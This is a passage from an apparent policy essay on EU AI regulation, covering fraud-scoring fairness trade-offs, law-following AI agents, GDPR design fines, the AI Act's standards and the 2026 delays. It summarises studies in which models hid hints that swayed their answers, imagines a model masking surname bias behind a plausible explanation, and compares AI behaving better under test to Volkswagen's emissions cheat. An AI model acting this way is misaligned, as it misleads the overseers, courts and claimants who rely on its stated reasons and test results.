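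If the catch rate and the accuracy of the flags are the same for both groups, only the middle term can differ, and it does whenever the fraud rates differ. The false alarm rates can then be equal only if the program flags no one wrongly. Better engineering still reduces the harm. If 90 per cent of flags were correct, the false alarm rates would fall to 1.7 and 0.7 per cent, although the ratio between them would stay the same.

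The office can make any two of the measures equal, at the expense of the third:

| What is equal | Fraud caught (A / B) | Honest claimants flagged (A / B) | Flags that are correct (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and accuracy of flags | 60% / 60% | 15% / 6.7% | 50% / 50% |
| Catch rate and false alarms | 60% / 60% | 10% / 10% | 60% / 40% |
| Accuracy of flags and false alarms | 27% / 60% | 6.7% / 6.7% | 50% / 50% |

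Reaching the second row would require a better program for group A, and it would expose more honest people in group B to suspicion. The office could reach the third row immediately by discarding more than half of group A's flags at random, but it would then miss most of the fraud in that group.

An engineer can calculate this table but has no special authority to choose among its rows. The choice determines which honest people the state will suspect, so it concerns a fundamental right. Under the principle of essentiality, parliament should therefore make the choice or at least set the criteria. Courts can then review the result under discrimination law. The proportionality test of Yeung and colleagues would require the office to justify the extra false alarms in group A, but it would not set an acceptable percentage.

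Lawmakers should also ask where the figures of 200 and 100 came from. If the office used to investigate group A more often, it will have found more fraud there, and part of the difference may come from those extra investigations. Lawmakers can reduce the harm from false alarms by deciding what happens after a flag, since a phone call does far less damage than cutting off the money someone needs for rent.

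### Democratic authorisation

The authority to score claimants has to come from parliament, and no program can supply it. Engineers can only help a little, by publishing the criteria in readable form and blocking any data source that the statute does not list.

"Democracy" is also too broad a word for a specification. Pohle remarks that talk of "democracy by design" misses the point unless one says which concept of democracy is meant, such as direct or representative, parliamentary or presidential. The difference would matter to the benefits office. If citizens can demand a referendum on the scoring criteria, they need to understand the criteria and have time to organise before the program starts. In a parliamentary system, it might be enough that a committee can question the minister.

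### Programs that cannot give reasons

Nemitz would bar public authorities from using a program if it both gives no reasons and makes decisions that humans cannot explain. If the program only flags a claimant's file for an official, who then finds an undeclared job and cites it in the decision, the office has given a proper reason even if nobody can explain the score. But the office has still not explained why it picked this claimant, which matters a great deal if it keeps picking people from group A.

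Language models can write a fluent explanation of anything, but the explanation may leave out what influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the answer in the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

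Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for a different failure in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and checked whether the models consistently answered yes to both or no to both and argued for each answer. They found this in 13 per cent of cases for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left out a hint that had changed its answer, so consistency is evidently not proof of candour. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the percentages may have changed a lot.

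Officials, like models, can give reasons that differ from what actually drove their decisions, and a court mostly asks whether the stated reasons justify the decision. If a claimant did hide a job, the decision to stop the payment may stand whatever prompted the investigation. On this view, a model's explanation is a draft that an official must check against the file, and Nemitz's requirement can be met. Discrimination is different because the cause of the decision matters. A model might rank a claim as suspicious because of a foreign surname and then write a sensible paragraph about missing payslips. Running the claim again with another surname might reveal this, even though reading the paragraph would not. This is a practical argument for Hildebrandt's testability, which does not depend on the model's explanation of its own output.

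### If it would be illegal for a human

Nemitz's simpler rule, that an act by AI is illegal if the same act by a human would be, avoids much of this difficulty. It works well where legality depends only on what happened. For example, an official can break discrimination law unintentionally by applying a criterion that puts foreign nationals at an unjustified disadvantage, so the same criterion is just as unlawful in a program.

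The rule is hard to apply to offences defined by intent, such as fraud. A claimant who forgets to declare a week's wages has made a false statement but has not committed fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. Suppose the claimant's AI agent fills in the form and omits the wages. Nemitz wants to leave intent aside. If that means removing it from the definition, every false statement by an agent becomes fraud, including slips that would be innocent if a person made them. If intent stays in the definition and a machine cannot have any, no agent ever commits fraud. Both results treat AI differently from humans. Attempts are harder still, because an agent that probes the office's login page could be testing its security or preparing a break-in, and the act would look the same.

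A legislature could deal with this by rewriting particular offences, for instance by requiring whoever runs an agent to correct its false statements. That would be sensible, but it would take much more work than the single principle Nemitz had in mind. The rule also leaves open who is responsible for the illegal act. And it can be too lenient, because some things are harmless only when people do them slowly. For example, an official may look at one claimant's public social media profile, but a program could check every claimant's profile every night.

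### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Nemitz by proposing that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer work as well as human experts. In high-stakes settings, especially government, developers would have to design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as legal actorship without legal personhood, so that an agent has duties without the full rights of a person. That should make the proposal easier for Nemitz to accept, since Pfeffer and colleagues insist that AI must never become a legal person.

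The best argument for the proposal is that an obedient AI agent would carry out abusive orders. Suppose a minister orders the benefits office to cut off people who criticise the government. Human officials might refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but an agent built only to carry out its user's wishes has neither. Legal immunities also often protect governments from later lawsuits. Nemitz's rule would make the cut-off illegal, whereas an agent built to follow the law would refuse to carry it out.

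O'Keefe and colleagues also reply to the hard-coding objection. Earlier scholars assumed that someone would have to translate laws into formal code, but current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language and look up changes. The rules therefore don't have to be fixed in code, though the question of who interprets them remains. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues ask whether such an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and note that developers would have to decide. Nemitz reserves interpretation for people, and in his 2026 book he denies that AI can weigh or judge at all. He could still accept an agent that stops and refers a doubtful order to a human, because the human would then make the judgment.

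Obeying the law too strictly could also be a problem. Workshop participants pointed out that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of. For example, a benefits office may require claimants to report every change in their household within a week, while its officials sensibly overlook a delay of two days. An AI agent that never overlooked anything would change what the rule means in practice, even though parliament had not amended it.

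Tests of legal ability are weak evidence of whether AI agents would obey the law. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These results show that models know a lot of law, but an agent can know that an act is illegal and do it anyway if that helps with its task. A test of compliance would have to give agents a goal that is easier to reach illegally and count how often they break the law to reach it.

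The workshop made more progress on negligence, which Nemitz's rule also leaves aside. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, so a court doesn't have to establish what anyone was thinking. One proposal would treat an AI's conduct as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI doing the same thing. Intent has no comparable standard, and although prosecutors might look for evidence of it in an agent's written reasoning, the experiments with hints suggest that this record can omit what actually led the agent to act.

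### Engineers for democracy

The AI Act obliges developers to protect democracy, fundamental rights and the rule of law as well as physical safety. Pfeffer and colleagues concede that such goals are "initially alien" to most engineers and their companies. Engineers are trained in safety but seldom learn about constitutions. In their own courses, Pfeffer and colleagues found that computer science students did not reliably know the basics of digital rights, such as the right to be forgotten.

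Their remedy is to train "engineers for democracy". Every science or engineering student would take at least one course on the social effects of their subject, and universities would add optional certificates and, later, master's degrees. The model is environmental engineering, which developed as a profession when the law began to require environmental impact assessments. To create similar demand, the authors want the law to reserve certain tasks for people with the new qualification, including certifying high-risk AI and assessing its impact on democracy.

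The comparison is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates what the new profession could do. An environmental engineer can compare the nitrate level in a river with a legal limit, whereas a democracy engineer at the benefits office would have no limit to compare the table of false alarms with, at least until a legislature or a technical standard set one. Training would help engineers notice that they are making a constitutional choice, which is valuable, but it would not give them the authority to make it.

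Pfeffer and colleagues themselves make a similar point. Engineers optimise by weighing competing qualities in a single evaluation criterion. But freedom, equality, justice and the other principles of a free society cannot all be fully realised at once, Pfeffer and colleagues argue, and no balance between them lasts, so a society has to keep weighing them through its courts and politics. Meanwhile, the benefits office needs a threshold for its flags. Its engineers can show parliament how each threshold would affect honest claimants in both groups, and they can build the program so that the office can change the threshold after the next judgment or election.

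## Whether the duty can be enforced

The supplier of the benefits office's program has little reason to build in safeguards if it faces no penalty for leaving them out. The best evidence on whether authorities can enforce a design duty comes from Article 25 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and is the model for Nemitz's proposal.

### Fines under Article 25

Some of the largest fines come from Ireland, where Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters. In 2021 journalists reported that a collection of Facebook users' personal data was circulating online. The Data Protection Commission (2022), Ireland's data protection authority, then examined Facebook's search function and the tools that match a user's phone contacts with accounts. Outsiders had used such tools to link phone numbers to profiles on a large scale. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset*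 ended with a fine of 265 million euros for breaches of Article 25(1) on design and Article 25(2) on default settings. Meta also had to change how it processed the data.

The Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta another 251 million euros over a 2018 breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts, 3 million of them in Europe. A feature that showed users how their profile looked to someone else interacted with a video uploader in a way that gave attackers access to other people's accounts. According to PogoWasRight's *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission slapped Meta with a €251 million fine*, 130 million euros of the fine was for poor design and 110 million for failing to protect data by default.

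The Data Protection Commission (2023) also fined TikTok 345 million euros, partly because the app had made children's accounts public by default in 2020. IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data* attributes 180 million euros of the fine to unclear information, which leaves at most 165 million for the design duty in Article 25 and several other provisions. According to an online tracker, *TikTok fined €345M over children's default settings*, TikTok's appeal was still pending in September 2026, and it doesn't have to pay until a court confirms the fine.

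Authorities can enforce a loosely worded design duty, but they do it slowly and the fines are small for companies of this size. The 2024 fine came six years after the breach and was about 0.2 per cent of Meta's yearly revenue, although the GDPR allows up to 2 per cent for a breach of Article 25. Nemitz, in *EU digital policy in 2025*, makes the same complaint about recent fines under the EU's platform laws, which ranged from 120 to 500 million euros. The Irish cases also concerned settings and flaws whose effects an investigator could demonstrate. An authority that accused a chatbot company of failing to protect democracy by design would have to prove much more.

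### Who has to comply, and with what

Meta and TikTok design the software they use, so the authority could fine them as controllers, but the benefits office buys its program from a supplier. If the program collects too much data, the office is liable under Article 25 of the GDPR, while Recital 78 says only that software producers should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account. Nemitz's duty on developers therefore goes further than the GDPR rule it is based on.

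The GDPR relies on customers to pass its requirements on to suppliers, but a small town can't dictate terms to Microsoft. Nemitz wants public buyers to use their combined buying power. Procurement rules would require a democracy impact assessment and democracy by design for every AI system in public services. This could work without a new duty on developers, because a supplier that wanted the contract would have to accept the terms. It would not affect a company that sells only to private customers.

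Legal scholars have also criticised Article 25 as too vague. In 2017, Lee Bygrave found its methods and limits unclear. He also thought it failed to address engineers directly and gave companies too little incentive to build privacy into their systems. Ari Waldman argued in 2020 that the wording barely tells companies what to design, and looked to the Court of Justice to define what it requires.

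Pfeffer and colleagues want developers to bear the uncertainty of open rules until courts settle their meaning, because developers earn money from a risky technology. A cautious company can stay within what the law clearly allows. The TikTok decision partly supports this view, because companies can no longer easily defend making children's accounts public by default. But the decision on that one setting took three years, and the appeal could still change the result.

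Their answer also suits Meta better than a start-up with two employees and no lawyer. It fits poorly with Nemitz's own test that a law must be clear enough for people to follow. A company fined heavily for failing to respect democracy could reasonably object that nobody had told it what to build.

### From principles to technical standards

The AI Act binds developers directly. Its aims include democracy and the rule of law, but its duties for high-risk AI come from product-safety law. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, make it keep logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy and security. No article requires an assessment of whether the system is good for democracy.

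Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. A provider may choose another method but must then show that it works just as well, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

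Standards committees consist largely of technical experts, many of whom work for the companies that will use the standards. This is sensible for technical questions such as the dimensions of a plug. For the fraud program, a standard could usefully prescribe how to measure false alarms in different groups. If it also set the largest acceptable gap between the groups, a private committee would be making a choice that belongs to parliament under the principle of essentiality. If it set no limit, the provider could follow the standard and still sell a program with a very large gap.

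Nemitz objects that industry representatives are blocking the standards, though he gives no example. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. That would reduce the influence of industry, but the rules still wouldn't be written by a parliament.

The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to have the most important ones ready by the end of 2026. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 still cites their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also requires the Commission to request more standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws.

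### Who checks a system before release

Pfeffer and colleagues write that manufacturers certify all their AI products themselves, with a "complete absence" of outside checks before release, even for high-risk AI. Article 43 of the AI Act, which covers conformity assessment, shows that this claim is too broad.

| System | Who checks it before release |
|---|---|
| AI for benefits, recruitment, education or elections, and most AI for policing | The provider |
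| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to check the system itself |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever must check the product under its own safety law, often an outside body |
| A general assistant that is not high-risk | Nobody, under Article 43 |

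Until the delayed standards for biometric systems exist, a company that sells face recognition must have an outside body check its product, but after that it may be able to do the check itself. For products already covered by their own laws, the European Union's amendments confirm that adding high-risk AI does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside body. If a product's law lets manufacturers who follow standards do their own checks, they may continue to do so, provided they also apply standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

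For most of the uses that matter for Nemitz's proposal, a supplier may declare that its own AI system complies. A benefits office can then use a supplier's fraud-detection program on thousands of people before any authority has looked at it.

### Testing AI like cars

Pfeffer and colleagues want outside checks on AI to become as normal as they are for cars and buildings. A new car model needs approval before it goes on sale in Europe, and a homeowner often needs permission even for a small extension, because it affects the neighbours. The group also wants AI systems tested for "democratic compatibility" before they are introduced.

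In car approval, a testing body examines sample cars, and the manufacturer then certifies that every car it builds matches the approved type. This works because stopping distance can be measured and every car of that type has the same brakes. Nobody has defined a comparable measure for an AI system's effect on democracy. An AI company may also change its model several times a year, so the law would have to specify which changes require a new test. The AI Act already requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to high-risk AI.

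A manufacturer can defeat a test, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran. An AI model could likewise behave better when it detects signs of a test. After the scandal, the EU required member states to also check cars already on the market. A testing scheme for AI would need to include checks on marketed systems from the start.

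Planning permission is closer to the proposal, because it involves judgement as well as measurement. Neighbours can object, and a public authority weighs their interests under rules adopted by elected politicians. People who receive benefits could have a similar say before their town introduces a program to detect fraud. But a planning officer considers one house on one street, while a general assistant has millions of users and no fixed purpose. Planning permission is therefore a much better model for a public authority's particular use of AI than for the release of ChatGPT.

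Testers are scarce too. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the system for conformity assessment has been delayed, and bodies that already test regulated products may temporarily assess the AI in them. If the EU extended outside testing to all high-risk AI now, many providers would have to wait, so it would make sense to begin with systems that public authorities use to make decisions about people.

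### Complaints and lawsuits

Most violations will come to light only after release, if at all. Pfeffer and colleagues want every EU digital law to provide three routes of enforcement:

- public authorities, which can act on their own initiative and must investigate complaints;
- lawsuits by affected people against companies or the state;
- lawsuits by civil society groups in the public interest.

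The GDPR already offers all three routes to some extent. A claimant who thinks the benefits office has misused their personal data can complain to the data protection authority, take the authority to court if it does nothing, and sue the office directly. A campaign group can help with each step. Because claimants have several routes, a company has less to gain from a timid or understaffed authority.

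The AI Act is weaker on this point. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in each country, but Pfeffer and colleagues consider it unclear whether a court would make that authority act. The third route exists in part, because Article 110 adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits. This helps people who buy a product from a company, but probably not someone whose benefits the state has stopped.

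To strengthen the first route, the authors propose a new reading of the AI Act. Product safety authorities traditionally have discretion over which complaints to pursue, since their job is to keep dangerous goods off the market in general. But the AI Act also protects individuals' fundamental rights, and Parliament added the fundamental rights impact assessment for that purpose. The authors conclude that in some cases, such as complaints about violations of fundamental rights, the authority's discretion could shrink to zero, so that it would have to follow up the complaint.

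This argument is plausible, but no court has adopted it yet. A duty to investigate would not necessarily lead to a penalty. The Court of Justice decided in 2024 that the GDPR does not require an authority to fine a company, or take any other corrective measure, for every breach it finds. Nemitz quotes the privacy group noyb, which says that fewer than 1.3 per cent of GDPR complaints lead to a fine. An authority that had to pursue every complaint would also have less time for its own inquiries, which produced the Irish fines. The duty would work best if it came with more staff and covered only complaints supported by some evidence.

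The 2026 amendments strengthen public enforcement at EU level by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for assistants whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and for AI that is part of a very large platform. The AI Office can fine the companies behind these systems for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. If a national authority asks it to act, it should reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses, but ordinary users have no such right to an answer.

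A single strong authority is better placed to enforce the law against OpenAI or Google than 27 small ones. But the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the US government. Pfeffer and colleagues fear that officials in Brussels already consider President Trump's reaction before they apply the law to American companies. Lawsuits are a useful safeguard because courts don't take part in those negotiations.

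### The Digital Omnibus on AI

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 and the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The main changes to the timetable are:

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
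| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

The delay also exempts more systems from the duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The company may also keep selling new copies of it. A recruitment program released in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from its release.

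The amendments also make it harder for outsiders to check a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk. The provider must still register the system and keep its full assessment for the authorities, but it no longer has to enter a summary of its reasons in the EU database.

The Commission defends the delay by citing problems that companies did not cause. The standards were late, and so were many national authorities and testing bodies. A small company would have had to guess what the law required or pay consultants who were also guessing, an expense that a large competitor could absorb. A maker of face recognition software might have needed a certificate from an outside body that did not yet exist. The European Union's regulation cites consultations with stakeholders and states that the changes do not reduce protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

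Nemitz replies that companies had enough time to prepare during the negotiations and the transition period that followed. He finds it unacceptable that a democratic law should have to wait for technical standards, especially if the industry can delay them. He also reports that consumer and digital rights groups fear people will remain exposed to biased hiring software and opaque surveillance without any legal remedy. This fear is overstated, because data protection and discrimination law still apply. But people who rely on those laws will not have the logs, documentation and human oversight that the AI Act would have required.

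The final law partly meets his objection about standards. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates now in force. Parliament and the member states removed this condition and fixed the dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready, unless the EU changes the law again.

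Pfeffer and colleagues also object to how the Commission prepared the package, which included separate proposals to weaken the GDPR. They write that the Commission skipped its usual prior consultation and impact assessment while the technology industry was spending record sums on lobbying in Brussels. The claim about consultation is open to dispute, since the Commission can point to consultations it held. The lack of a full impact assessment is more serious, because an assessment would have had to compare the savings for companies with the harm people might suffer in another 16 months without the safeguards.

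The changes do not satisfy critics of the AI Act either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the EU has only gained time. If she is right, companies will face the same burden in December 2027.

### Does regulation hold back innovation?

A wider dispute about Europe's economy underlies the delay. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, written for the Commission, Mario Draghi found that the EU depends on other countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. He blamed this partly on burdensome regulation. Nemitz accepts the figure but calls the criticism of EU digital law unsubstantiated. Pfeffer and colleagues add that US companies already dominated the European market before the GDPR applied. The legal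 scholar Anu Bradford, whom they cite, attributes Europe's weakness largely to other causes, including its fragmented market and a shortage of risk capital.

The timing is a good argument against blaming the GDPR for American dominance. Later rules could still be a burden, though, and a small European company may well find them harder to bear than Google does.

Pfeffer and colleagues go further and argue that good regulation produces innovation. Environmental law created a market for cleaner technology, and they doubt that rivers would have become clean or cars safer without regulation. They say such laws must set clear expectations, but they also praise open legal standards, which leave room for methods not yet invented. Environmental law can do both by limiting how much of a pollutant a factory releases and leaving the method to its engineers. A general duty to respect democracy leaves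 both the goal and the method open. Parliament could give developers a clearer goal by starting with narrower duties, such as a required test score for chatbots that give voting advice.
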